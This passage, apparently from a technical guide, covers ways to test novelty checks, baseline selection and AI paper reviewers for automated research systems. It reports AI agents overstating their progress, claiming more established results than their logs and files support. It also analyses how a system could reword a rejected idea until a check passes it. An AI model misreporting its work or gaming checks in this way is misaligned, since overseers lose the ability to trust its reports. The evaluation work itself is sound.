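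In total, the check rejected one in 26, though it caught 97% of the disguised copies. The sample is small and experts often disagree about such cases, but I think this result is the most important limit on the headline figures. A disguised copy contains every part of its source, whereas an idea that a model reaches on its own may share only its central method with earlier work, as QuietStart does with the whale article. CLAIMNOV seems to detect copies well, but its acceptance of an idea is weak evidence that the idea is new.

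The test is a weak measure of search, because finding the source is easy in a pool of 20 papers. BM25 ranked the source first for nearly every disguise in a sample of 347. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the pools for 40 sources to about 200 papers, CLAIMNOV's catches at level 4 fell from 35 to 28 of 40, while CoI-Agent caught 35 with the larger pools. A live database contains millions of papers, and in Gupta and Pruthi's experiment, most detection failures occurred during the search.

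Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the proposals and judged them, and models can favour their own text. Two judges from other developers offer some reassurance. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b caught 287 of the 347 disguises and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick caught 304, compared with 334 for Sonnet 4.6. On the 400 later-published ideas, gpt-oss-120b raised 1 false alarm and Llama 4 Maverick raised 26, compared with 6 for Sonnet 4.6. However, Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the proposals they judged.

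The test covers only AI research proposals written in English. It also doesn't show what happens when the system replaces a rejected idea with a new one. A pilot with 40 ideas was too small to show this, because CLAIMNOV rejected only three of them and CoI-Agent only one.

### Changing the pool and watching the score

Some checks give a novelty score instead of a verdict. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, test these by changing the pool of papers used for comparison in a way that should move the score in a known direction, then counting how often it does. This doesn't require deciding in advance which papers are new. For example, adding a copy of a paper to its own pool should lower its novelty score, and removing the works it cites should raise it.

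The tests used 1,000 papers from ten areas of AI, with pools of roughly 1,200 to 1,900 papers. One test reworded a quarter of a paper's claims and added each to the abstract of a different paper in the pool. This imitates an idea whose parts are already scattered across the literature. The table gives the share of papers for which the score moved the right way.

| Scoring method | Copy added | Paraphrase added | Quarter of the claims added | Cited papers removed |
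|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance to the nearest paper | 100% | 99% | 66% | 59% |
| How crowded the embedding neighbourhood is | 99% | 97% | 53% | 79% |
| AI Scientist, first version (three areas only) | 70% | 73% | 50% | 64% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 100% | 60% | 2% | 3% |
| RAG-Novelty | 28% | 26% | 24% | 23% |

A random score would move in the right direction about half the time. A rate far below 50% means that the score usually didn't change, which counts as a failure. RAG-Novelty retrieves similar papers and then has a language model score the paper being checked. For most papers, the score stayed the same even when the pool contained an exact copy.

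The first AI Scientist's check detected 70% of copies in this test, although it detected every disguised paper in the other. The two figures measure different things. Liu and Zhai looked for a drop in the probability that the model assigned to "novel". They also ran the check on GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, because its output includes these probabilities.

Removing the cited papers is the test closest to the problem of missing baselines, since those are the works a paper builds on. The best method reacted correctly for 79% of papers. All the strong methods did worse on this test than when Liu and Zhai replaced the whole pool with papers from another field.

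OpenNovelty gives no score, so the test was whether it names planted papers. On 100 papers about drug discovery and code generation, it traced all the exact copies, 96% to 100% of the paraphrases, and 76% to 78% of the cases with scattered claims. It made no false attributions on 99 unaltered controls, though it marked about 12% of their contributions as already known. These results are useful because OpenNovelty's creators had not yet compared it with expert judgments, but they come from planted text and a controlled pool.

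Real prior work was much harder to detect. In 197 cases where an ICLR reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty, Liu and Zhai expanded the pool to include the paper the reviewer named. This changed the distance to the nearest paper in only 25% of cases, because an added paper has no effect unless it becomes the nearest. The added paper had a median rank of eight, so a check that reads the eight nearest papers would include it about half the time.

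They also measured how often human authors leave out such papers. Of the 563 disputes in which they could identify the earlier paper, 353 (63%) involved a submission that hadn't cited it. A reviewer had complained in every case, so the figure isn't a rate for submissions in general.

### Later papers and expert opinions as the standard

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) scores generated ideas by comparing them with later papers. A Llama model wrote 200 ideas, half after retrieving literature from before June 2023 and half without retrieval. Jiang compared their embeddings with those of 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025. An idea's score depends on the citations and venue of the best paper it matches, and an idea with no match scores zero.

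Of the ideas written with retrieved literature, 81% matched a later paper, compared with 42% of those written without it. An AI judge still rated the second group as more novel (7.11 versus 6.68 out of 10). Within the first group, ideas with higher novelty ratings tended to have lower HindSight scores (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang concludes that AI judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel.

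The design can't rule out a simpler explanation. HindSight never checks whether an idea was already in the literature before June 2023. An idea that repeats a popular line of work will resemble many later papers, and a judge would be right to rate its novelty low. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by also requiring that no earlier paper in the pool contain any of the idea's contributions. The Llama model may also have been trained on some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate, because its training data ran until December 2023. HindSight is better suited to testing whether a system anticipates what researchers will work on.

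Other tests compare a model's assessment with expert opinions. *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses reviewers' comments on the novelty of 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. A model receives the novelty claims from a paper's introduction and writes its own assessment. The best model covered only about 27% of the reviewers' points.

NovBench wouldn't show whether a check can find a missing baseline, because it doesn't score whether the model names the right earlier paper. Its measure of correctness only compares the model's shares of positive, neutral and negative comments with the reviewers' shares. If the reviewers' comments are half praise and half criticism, a model with the same split gets full marks, even if it criticises what the reviewers praised.

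*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) supplies related work along with the ideas. Its collection, RINoBench, contains 1,381 ideas from ICLR submissions, with novelty scores from 1 to 5 based on the reviewers' ratings. The best of seven models, GPT-5, reached a macro-F1 of 17.2 out of 100, and no model identified any of the 15 test ideas with a novelty score of 1. When Schopf and colleagues later gave six other models a plain prompt, the best macro-F1 was 17.1.

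RINoBench takes its related work from the papers that each submission cites. If a submission leaves out its closest prior work, the judge does not receive that work either. Schopf and Färber also kept only ideas for which the cited papers or the idea itself supported every argument in the reviewers' reasons. This filter makes the data cleaner but tends to exclude cases where a reviewer pointed to a missing paper.

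Agreement with experts can also be misleading. Liu and Zhai compared several methods with ICLR reviewers' novelty scores, and RAG-Novelty agreed with them best by far, with a correlation of 0.69. When they replaced the information retrieved for each paper with that retrieved for a random other paper, the correlation was still 0.68. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation disappeared. RAG-Novelty had apparently learned to recognise papers that reviewers like, without using the earlier literature.

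A score can be misread even when the labels are right. In the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn against treating the Idea Novelty Checker's result on 58 known ideas as its overall accuracy. On 32 ideas it hadn't seen before, its accuracy was 81%, measured against experts' labels.

### A small test of one's own check

A team can test its own check with far fewer papers. Thirty sources with one disguise each are enough for a first result. Four disguises of the same paper add much less information than four different papers, because a check that detects one disguise will probably detect the others.

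1. Choose 30 papers from the field in which the check will work, all published after the judge model's training data end.
2. Have a model from a different developer rewrite each one at level 3, and have a person confirm that the idea is still the same.
3. Build a pool of at least 200 related papers for each proposal, and run the check with the source in the pool and again without it.
4. Collect 30 generated ideas that a person considers already done because of a particular paper, and run those too. Copies alone are too easy, as CLAIMNOV's results show.
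5. For every proposal, including those that the check accepts, record which papers it names.

If the check catches all 30 disguised papers, its true catch rate is probably above 90% (0.05^(1/30) = 0.905, the lower limit at 95% confidence). If it rejects none of them after their sources are removed, the true rate of these rejections is probably below 10%. One or two mistakes would loosen these limits considerably. Thirty papers are also too few to distinguish two checks that perform as similarly as CLAIMNOV and CoI-Agent.

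The three rounds need 90 verdicts. Liu and colleagues measured a cost of $0.01 to $0.04 for each final call to the judge, so 90 of these calls come to less than $4. The main requirement is time for a person to read the 30 generated ideas against the earlier papers.

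## Testing the whole chain, from search to comparison table

Even if a novelty check names the whale article, QuietStart's results table may leave it out, because the system also has to plan the comparison and run it. A test of the complete system starts with a known earlier paper, the target. It records whether the system finds the target, recognises it as closely related, plans to use its method as a baseline and runs that method.

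The complete test is a proposal, and no published study appears to have followed known targets through all four steps. Researchers have tried parts of it:

- Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchFlow-Eval*, scored nine systems on seven stages of a research project, from literature review to finished paper. (This is not the Jiang who wrote *HindSight*.) They graded the work at each stage but did not track any particular baseline.
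- Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTRICITE*, separated search failures from selection failures for agents that look for a missing citation.
- Zhang and colleagues looked for planned baselines that never appeared in ResearchArena's code, but they had no targets chosen in advance.
- Liu and colleagues tested the verdict alone and ran a small pilot in which rejected ideas went back for rewriting.

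### Choosing topics and recording each step

Each topic needs a brief that leads the system to an idea close to the target, and naming a field isn't enough to do that. In ResearchArena, Claude Code wrote three papers on data integration and cleaning. One was about repairing data under several constraints, another was about errors in matching records, and only the third overlapped with ShapleyPipe. If ShapleyPipe had been the target, the other two runs would have been useless. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by stating both the research problem and the core idea in their brief.

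Recent papers whose results tables already include a close competitor are a good source of topics. Someone rewrites the paper as a brief, and the competitor becomes the target. The results table also shows that the competitor's method can be made to run. However, human authors found all of these targets, so they may be easier to find than most. Adding a few papers that reviewers named as missing from a submission would help correct for this.

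| Step | Counts as a yes if | Evidence in a ResearchArena run |
|---|---|---|
| Found | The target appears in any search result the system receives | The agent's search records |
| Recognised | The system notes that the target shares the idea's problem or method | The related-work entry in the idea file |
| Planned | The plan lists the target's method as a baseline | The plan file |
| Run | The method ran and its score is in the paper's table | The baseline's code, logs and results file, and the paper |

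A paper's presence in a list does not show that the system recognised it. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) describes a run in which an agent had to identify a mosque. The agent's search returned three of the four relevant pages, but the agent opened only sections of a different page, about the largest mosques, and gave the wrong name.

The evidence should come from logs and files, because systems overstate their progress. In Jiang and colleagues' first run, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported success on eight of the ten claims they had to establish, but only three of Sol's and four of Astra's met the criteria. Automated scoring in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reads a single decision file that the agent writes. That is convenient, but including a field for the closest prior work would prompt the system to look for it and so change the result.

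Crashes need their own category. Jiang and colleagues ran AutoResearchClaw twice, and it failed at the same stage both times, once because of a missing software import and once because it misidentified the dataset. Such a crash keeps the target out of the table but is weak evidence about how the system chooses baselines.

### How the losses multiply

Suppose a system finds 60% of the targets, recognises 90% of those it finds, plans 70% of those it recognises and runs 80% of those it plans. For 100 targets, the result is:

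| Step | Success rate at this step | Targets left | Targets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 0.6 | 60 | 40 |
| Recognised | 0.9 | 54 | 6 |
| Planned | 0.7 | 38 | 16 |
| Run | 0.8 | 30 | 8 |

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.30

Only about 30% of the targets reach the comparison table, although no single step's success rate looks very low. Even a system that succeeded 90% of the time at each of the four steps would lose about a third of the targets (1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34).

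The final percentage doesn't show which stage to fix. A second system with rates of 0.95, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 also gets 30% of the targets into the table. Perfect search would raise the first system to 50% but the second only to about 32%, because its main weakness is planning. An average over separate tests can't replace the rates for each stage either. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues point out in their survey of evaluation methods that AstaBench's overall score, for example, does not come from one connected research run.

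Choi and colleagues measured search, the first part of the chain. They removed a citation from a passage in a published paper and asked an agent to find the cited work through Semantic Scholar.

| Model | Found the cited paper | Chose it once found | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 84.2% | 49.4% |
| AttriCite (Qwen3-4B after training on this task) | 68.1% | 87.7% | 59.8% |
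| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.9% | 89.8% | 63.7% |

All three models lose more papers in search than in selection, and most of the improvement from training came from better search. But the task is easier than finding prior work for a new idea, because the passage was written about the missing paper, and Choi and colleagues kept only passages for which a simple query returned that paper in the top 20 results.

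The steps can also affect one another. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved text, found that better retrieval did not always produce better answers. One possible reason is that extra text makes the answer harder to work out. A research system that reads 200 abstracts instead of 20 might likewise find more targets and recognise a smaller share of them.

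### Handing the system the paper

If QuietStart's table lacks the whale method, the tester can repeat the run with the whale article inserted into the search results. If the system now runs the method, the original problem was the search. If the method is still missing from the table, the problem is in selection or a later step, and better queries won't fix it. Results vary from run to run, so the tester should use many topics and compare how often the relevant prior method appears in the table with and without the inserted article.

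The article should appear among the other results in the same format. Putting it alone in the prompt would signal that it matters, which is part of what the system has to work out.

The same method works for the later steps. With the rates above, and assuming they stay the same, the tester should see these results:

| What the system receives | Steps it still has to complete | Targets in the table |
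|---|---|---|
| Only the brief | All four | 30% |
| The target among its search results | Recognise, plan, run | 50% |
| A note that the target is the closest prior work | Plan, run | 56% |
| A plan that includes the target as a baseline | Run | 80% |

Search misses 40 of the 100 targets, but giving the later steps every target adds only 20 to the table, because those steps lose 20 of those 40. If the second row were 40% instead of the predicted 50%, the targets that search misses would probably also be harder to recognise. That is plausible, since unfamiliar vocabulary can make a paper both harder to find and harder to recognise.

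*Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) uses the same design for software that answers questions about long documents. In some conditions, the software receives the correct pages while everything else stays fixed.

The nearest equivalent for research systems is Jiang and colleagues' comparison of end-to-end and stagewise runs. In an end-to-end run, each stage builds on the system's own earlier work, while in a stagewise run, each stage starts from correct material for all the earlier stages, taken from a published paper on decoding movement from brain recordings. Scores for carrying out the experiments were higher in the stagewise runs, by 19.5 points out of 100 for Codex (GPT-5.5), 31.4 for Claude Code (Opus 4.8) and 18.9 for Kimi Code (K3).

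Some of what looks like poor experimental work therefore probably begins earlier, for example with a poor plan. But each stage in a stagewise run also had a fresh workspace and its own time limit, so better inputs may not explain the whole gain. The main results come from one task, with a second as a check.

### Controls

The target should be newer than the model's training data, so that the model can't recall it, but older than the run's cutoff date. Limiting search dates doesn't prevent recall because, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, the paper may have been in the training data. The tester can also switch off the model's search tools, ask it for the closest prior work, and drop any topic for which it names the target.

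The tester should split the results by the target's age, since the newest papers are harder to find, and by how much its vocabulary differs from the brief's. To measure the vocabulary difference, they can calculate the proportion of keywords shared by the brief and the target's abstract, then divide the topics at the median. A system that finds 80% of the targets with similar wording and 40% of those with different wording averages 60%, but it needs queries that make better use of other fields' vocabulary.

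All runs should search the same saved copy of the literature. Semantic Scholar keeps changing, so a system tested in June may have an easier or harder task than one tested in March. Choi and colleagues used the live index and recorded the search dates and the papers returned, which helps explain differences but doesn't remove them. The copy has to be large, because finding the target among 20 papers is easy. It should leave out the paper the brief is based on and any later paper that discusses it alongside the target, since either could reveal the answer. For the same reason, the system can't have open web access during the test.

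A second expert should confirm that the target belongs in the comparison. The expert reads the brief and five candidate papers, without knowing which is the target, and picks those that a fair results table needs. If the expert doesn't pick the target, the topic should be dropped. This check matters because Liu and colleagues' annotators rejected most of the supposed disputes over prior work that they checked. A system that runs one of the expert's other picks instead of the target should get separate credit.

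At least one of the five should be a decoy, a paper on the same topic that the comparison doesn't need. A system that labels every paper as close would identify all the targets but also accept any decoys.

People should settle unclear cases of recognition. In Jiang and colleagues' first run, Claude Opus 5 judged that the nine systems had met 14 of 90 required claims, while GPT-6 Astra accepted only five from the same evidence. The other three steps need less judgment, since a paper is either in the search results or not. But a preprint and its published version can have different records, so Choi and colleagues match papers by identifier first and then by title.

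### How many topics the test needs

The margin of error for a measured rate *p* over *n* topics is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a measured rate of 30%, this gives:

| Topics | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±16 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 323 | ±5 points |

Thirty topics can show that a system usually leaves the target out, but not much more. A tester needs about 93 topics per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one that scores 30% and one that scores 50%. Testing both systems on the same topics usually reduces that number, because some topics are hard for both.

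The later steps have even less data. With 30 topics and the rates above, only about 11 targets reach the plan, so the 80% rate for running them has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. Putting the target directly into the plan lets all 30 topics test the last step.

Like several disguises of one paper, repeated runs on one topic add less information than new topics would. If each topic has *m* runs and the outcomes within a topic have a correlation of *r*, the runs are worth about

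total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. Three runs on each of 30 topics, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth 90 / 2 = 45. Ninety topics with one run each cost the same and are worth 90. Some repetition is still useful because it separates bad luck from a consistent failure. If the system misses the whale article in all three runs, the cause is probably its vocabulary. If it misses the article once, a second search may be enough.

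A perfect result can also mislead. Thirty successes in a row only show that the miss rate is probably no higher than about 10%, because a system with that miss rate would get through 30 independent trials without a miss about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). It takes 59 trials without a miss to show that the rate is probably below 5%, and 299 to show that it is probably below 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit when there are no misses.

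At ResearchArena's average of about $9 per paper, 90 complete runs would cost around $800. FARS, a larger automated system from the company Analemma, reportedly cost about $1,040 per paper, so the same test would cost nearly $94,000. Experiments took 67% to 83% of the agents' time in ResearchArena, so a tester can save a lot by stopping most runs after the plan. These shortened runs test the first three steps, and a smaller set of complete runs can test the fourth. The results apply only to the models tested, and Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend repeating such measurements whenever the models change.

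### When the system rewrites an idea until it passes

Some systems respond to a rejection by rewriting the idea and checking it again. For example, after a check rejects QuietStart because of the whale article, the model might reword the idea as "calibrating a classifier on the interval before vocalisation". This is the same method, but the second check may not match it to the article.

If CLAIMNOV's 3% miss rate for disguised copies applied independently to each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten gets through would be

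1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

or 26%. After 23 attempts it is about even.

Treating attempts as independent is a strong assumption, and the true chance that a copy slips through could be lower or higher. Resubmitting the same text hardly helps, because the check usually repeats its verdict. When Liu and colleagues reran CLAIMNOV's final judge twice on 474 identical inputs, four verdicts changed in one rerun and three in the other. A rewrite may have a better chance, especially if the model receives the reason for the rejection and the name of the matching paper, because it can then change the details that revealed the copy. CLAIMNOV missed 8% of the most heavily disguised copies. At that rate, the chance that at least one slips through in ten independent attempts is 57%.

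A second check helps less than an independent one would, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, two checks that each miss 3% of copies would both miss the same copy only 0.09% of the time. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine AI judges that was worth about two independent votes.

The 3% also applies only to deliberate copies. Of 407 generated ideas that a model had matched to an earlier paper, CLAIMNOV rejected 72 (18%). Some of the 407 matches were wrong, but many unoriginal ideas probably pass without any rewriting.

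The pilot tested the loop itself on 40 ideas, 20 derived from each of two published papers, with pools of about 180 earlier papers. Each check started with the same ideas. After a rejection, the generator received the reason and the cited paper, and could try up to three more times.

| Check | First ideas rejected | Checks per accepted idea | Cost per accepted idea | Time per accepted idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
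| CLAIMNOV | 3 of 40 | 1.08 | $0.087 | 13.8 seconds |
| CoI-Agent | 1 of 40 | 1.03 | $0.047 | 22.2 seconds |

The averages work out to 43 checks for CLAIMNOV and 41 for CoI-Agent, so all four rejected ideas passed after a single rewrite. The pilot doesn't show whether the rewrites changed the ideas or only their wording. CLAIMNOV cost more here because it compares individual claims, and the number of comparisons grows with the pool. Either check costs very little compared with an experiment, so cost is no reason to skip it.

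Liu and colleagues left a full study for later because it would take a lot of computing and because judging ideas written in response to a rejection may require many human annotators.

A larger test would be much more efficient if it started with disguised copies of known papers, because each rejection starts a rewriting loop and CLAIMNOV would reject about 97 of 100 copies. At the pilot's rate, it would reject only seven or eight of every 100 ordinary ideas. The tester would allow up to ten attempts and save every version. A person who doesn't know the verdicts would then compare each accepted version with the original paper and decide whether the idea had really changed.

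## Checking a finished paper for missing baselines

Someone who tests a research system can choose the missing paper in advance. A reviewer with a finished manuscript has to work out which method is missing, if any. These six steps start with the cheapest checks:

1. List the claims. Copy every statement that the work is new, better, faster or cheaper, including those in the abstract and conclusion.
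2. List the baselines with the year each one first became public. Leave out variants of the paper's own method.
3. Compare the related-work section with the results table. A recent method that appears in the text but not in the table needs an explanation.
4. Search independently for recent methods on the same benchmark. The reference list can't reveal work that the authors never found.
5. Compare the plan and the code with the paper. Look for baselines that the system planned but never ran, ran but never reported, or reported without running.
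6. Ask for the one comparison that would settle the claim. Authors can satisfy a request for "more baselines" with weak ones.

The first step matters because a claim can be wrong even when every number is right. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes an audit of a paper that an earlier version of its system had written. The auditing agents objected that the paper presented a known filter as a new method and a hypothesis as a finding. Fixing these mistakes wouldn't have changed any number, so checking only the numbers could not have caught them.

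### An audit of an invented results table

Suppose an automated system has written a paper about air-quality sensors, which sometimes fail and leave gaps in their records. Its method, GapWeaver, estimates the missing readings from neighbouring sensors and gives more weight to those upwind. A public benchmark, AirGap, hides some real readings and measures how far each method's estimates are from them. The paper, dated June 2026, contains this table, to which the reviewer has added the years:

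| Method | Year | Average error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nearby sensors | 2009 | 5.8 |
| Recurrent neural network | 2018 | 4.7 |
| GapWeaver without wind | new | 4.3 |
| GapWeaver | new | 3.9 |

The paper claims that GapWeaver is the first method to fill sensor gaps using wind direction, that it is the most accurate method on AirGap, and that the wind weighting reduces the error. The last claim needs no outside baseline, because the bottom two rows of the table test it directly. For the second claim, the newest outside baseline is eight years old. The table omits a 2024 graph network that the related-work section cites for its strong results on AirGap.

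A search for "AirGap", sorted newest first, finds a 2025 paper that reports an error of 3.4 for its own method and 3.8 for the graph network. Both errors are lower than GapWeaver's, but they don't yet show that either method is better, because the 2025 researchers hid 10% of the readings and GapWeaver's paper hid 30%, which is harder. Another search about wind and pollution finds a 2021 paper that weights weather stations by wind direction to map smoke.

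The reviewer then opens the files. The plan lists the graph network as a baseline, but the network's folder contains only a note that the job ran out of memory. The paper doesn't mention the failed run.

Running GapWeaver with 10% of the readings hidden takes less work than running the 2025 method with 30% hidden, because both competitors already have published scores at the 10% setting. If GapWeaver's error is clearly above 3.4 on the same data and measure, the second claim fails, and nobody has to get another group's code working. If the error is below 3.4, the authors should still run the 2025 method, because its published score may come from weak tuning.

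| Claim | Audit finding | Request |
|---|---|---|
| First to use wind direction | A 2021 paper uses the same weighting for another task | Cite it and narrow the claim |
| Most accurate on AirGap | Two newer methods exist, with scores from an easier setting | Run GapWeaver with 10% hidden |
| Wind weighting reduces the error | The scores match the result files | Report the spread over repeated runs |

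### How ScholarPeer looks for missing baselines

Software can take over part of this work, especially the independent search. Goyal, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *ScholarPeer*, describe a reviewing system from Google in which several AI agents divide the task:

1. A summary agent extracts the paper's claims, method and results.
2. A literature agent looks for 30 to 50 important papers from before the submission date. Another agent then looks for gaps in that list, in three rounds.
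3. A "historian" turns the list into a short account of how the field developed and what would now count as a significant contribution.
4. The "baseline scout" identifies the paper's datasets and baselines, searches for leading methods from the previous three years, and lists the methods and datasets that the paper lacks.
5. Further agents write about ten questions on novelty and soundness, using all this material, and answer them.
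6. A final agent writes the review.

The final agent's prompt includes the paper, the summary, and the questions and answers, but not the scout's list. A missing baseline therefore reaches the review only if it appears in the questions or answers, or if the final agent identifies it independently.

A published example suggests that this loses information. The paper under review, DBRNet, estimates how a continuous treatment such as a drug dose affects each person. The scout listed three missing methods: SCIGAN (2020), End-to-End Balancing (2022) and double machine learning (2018). It also noted that the paper discusses SCIGAN but leaves it out of the main results table, an omission the third step of the audit should catch. The final review included only End-to-End Balancing from the scout's list and added ADMIT (2022).

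The same review describes the comparison as largely limited to methods from 2021 and earlier, but ScholarPeer's own summary lists TransTEE, which its historian dates to 2022, among the baselines. The complaint about End-to-End Balancing may still be right, but anyone using such a review should also read the scout's list and check both the review and the list against the paper.

Goyal and colleagues tested ScholarPeer on 1,786 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2025. ScholarPeer ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, served as the judge. The judge received two anonymous reviews of each paper in random order and chose the better one, overall and on four qualities. The table shows ScholarPeer's results against five competitors. The remaining cases were mostly ties.

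| Competitor | Overall: won / lost | Technical accuracy: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer-14B | 90.5% / 8.8% | 77.3% / 12.7% |
| AI Scientist v2's reviewer, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and search | 78.6% / 21.4% | 46.2% / 28.8% |
| A single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent with search | 70.0% / 29.1% | 37.2% / 36.0% |
| AgentReview, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and search | 54.9% / 44.6% | 30.5% / 36.0% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer (50 papers only) | 54% / 46% | 36% / 32% |

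ScholarPeer won 27 of 50 comparisons against the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which is compatible with a true win rate of about 40% to 68%. More importantly, its large leads are mostly on qualities other than accuracy. Against a single agent with the same model and search tool, it won 73.9% of the comparisons on constructive value but was about level on accuracy.

Goyal and colleagues tested the scout by removing it and comparing the resulting reviews of 200 papers with those from AI Scientist v2's reviewer. The win rate fell from 85% to 76%. Removing the questions and answers lowered it more, to 59%. The judge evidently preferred reviews that drew on the scout's work, but win rates don't measure how many of the methods the scout named belonged in the papers.

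A review takes about ten minutes and costs about $1.20. That is worthwhile even if the scout's list of papers is often wrong, because a person can check it. Conferences can afford it too. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that AI reviews for AAAI-26, a large AI conference, cost less than $1 per paper.

### False reports of missing baselines

Goyal and colleagues don't report how many of the "missing" baselines were irrelevant, too recent, already in the paper or invented. Their human checks are also small. The AI judge agreed with human experts in 88% of cases on a sample of 100 papers. Experts who didn't know which system wrote each review preferred ScholarPeer to five competitors, with 20 papers per competitor. Agreement about which review is better is weak evidence that each criticism in the preferred review is true.

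The judge's instructions make this problem worse because they allow it to search the web when it assesses novelty and significance, but not when it assesses technical accuracy. A confident, specific but mistaken request for a baseline could therefore count in a review's favour. The scout's prompt also tells the model to find what the authors "are HIDING" and to explain why each missing method is "a critical omission". There is no field for explaining why the method might not belong.

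ICLR publishes its reviews, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may have learned some of the test papers' missing baselines from human reviewers' complaints in its training data. Testing the scout on papers that appeared after the model's training would avoid this.

Other evaluations mostly don't count false reports of this kind. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measures false alarms on clean papers, but only for errors such as wrong calculations and unsupported citations. It excludes novelty and the adequacy of experiments because questions about them generally have no clear correct answer.

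The closest evidence comes from *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026), which asked models whether anyone had already studied the questions behind 40 newly accepted papers. Sometimes a model described an earlier paper as a near match, meaning that the paper answered the question or differed in only one core part, such as the method or the outcome. An independent check found a much looser match in 34 of 43 such cases. When the models compared each paper with the question separately, using the full text where they had it, they rejected 31 of these 34 wrong matches.

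This second look doesn't reject everything, since the models kept 230 of 245 correct matches on another set of questions, each of which Zyskind had made by changing one part of a question that a published paper answers. These tests concern research questions rather than baselines, but they support the low-effort precaution of having a fresh session compare each method on a scout's finished list with the paper, one at a time.

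The details of each reference need checking too. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references supplied by AI systems from mid-2025. Only 3% were invented, but 64% cited a real paper and had at least one detail wrong. A wrong year can make a paper that came out after the one being checked look like a missing baseline.

A complaint about missing baselines is hard to check if it doesn't name the missing method. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that weak comparison with baselines was a particularly common criticism in AI-written reviews. Some of these complaints are surely justified, but a complaint that a model makes about many papers is weak evidence of a problem in any one of them.

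This check can't yet be automated reliably. *Peerispect* (2026) describes a tool that compares reviewers' statements with the manuscript. In their survey of evaluation methods, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report that the best accuracy in sorting Peerispect's 150 real statements into four categories was 28.7%. Guessing would give 25% if the categories were equally common. The manuscript alone is also not enough to determine whether a method it omits is relevant.

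Counting false reports by hand would be fairly simple. Someone who knows the field takes 200 baselines that a scout has reported as missing and asks five questions about each:

- Does the paper that describes it exist?
- Was it public before the cutoff date?
- Is it really absent from the manuscript, including the appendix?
- Does it address the same task?
- Would its score affect one of the claims?

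Any "no" makes the report false. If 10% of the 200 reports are false, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

The opposite error, failing to notice an omission, needs a different test. *AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024) used a language model to introduce shortcomings into papers, including missing comparisons, to see which ones AI reviewers notice. A tester could delete the strongest baseline from a published paper's results table, remove every other mention of it, and record whether the AI reviewer names it. The papers should be newer than the reviewer's training data.

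### Reviewing with and without the files

A reviewer needs the code, logs and result files to find out whether a system ran a baseline and left out the score, because a search can't reveal this. In Zhang and colleagues' study of the ResearchArena papers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer read only the manuscripts, and the three agents that wrote the papers did the artifact-aware review.

Average scores fell in the artifact-aware review, by 0.85 points for Claude Code's papers, 0.42 for Codex's and 0.86 for Kimi Code's. The files probably account for part of this, but the two reviews also used different reviewers and instructions. Scores in the artifact-aware review varied greatly by reviewer. For the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average of 2.89, Claude Code 3.95 and Kimi Code 5.69. To isolate the effect of the files, the same model would have to review each paper with and without them.

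Individual cases are more convincing. One of Claude Code's papers on compilers reports an evaluation on 87 benchmark programs, but its files support only 20. A reviewer could not have learned this from the manuscript. Reviewers with access to the files can find dropped and invented baselines in the same way. The files are little help in a case like ShapleyPipe, where the closest method may never have come up during the project.

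Zhang and colleagues also tested the Stanford Agentic Reviewer on 200 human-written papers from ICLR 2025.

| | Stanford Agentic Reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 accepted papers | 5.59 | 6.54 |
| 100 rejected papers | 5.34 | 5.02 |
| Difference | 0.25 | 1.52 |

The scores within each group vary far more than the 0.25-point gap between the group averages (the standard deviations are 0.59 and 0.75). If the scores follow a bell curve, an accepted paper would outscore a rejected one only about 60% of the time. The tool gives no verdict, so Zhang and colleagues read its reviews and judged that it recommended 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones.

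The comparison with people is less fair than it appears, because the human scores helped decide which papers ICLR accepted, so a large difference between accepted and rejected papers was almost guaranteed. Even so, the tool's difference of 0.25 points makes its score a poor filter, and the score gives no information about any particular baseline.

The five searches required in the artifact-aware review covered:

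- the paper's exact title
- the main technique together with the field
- the key baselines and related papers, to find what those papers cite
- the main components of the method in combination
- the last three years of the target conference

These five searches look for similar methods, and none uses the benchmark's name, so they could easily miss a strong competitor with a different approach, such as the 2025 method in the AirGap example. Their results also feed into the novelty score. The instructions on experiments cover matters such as repeated runs and fair comparisons, but their only requirement for choosing baselines is to include at least two meaningful ones. A sixth search, for recent results on each benchmark in the paper, would close this gap.

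### How well reviewers notice omissions

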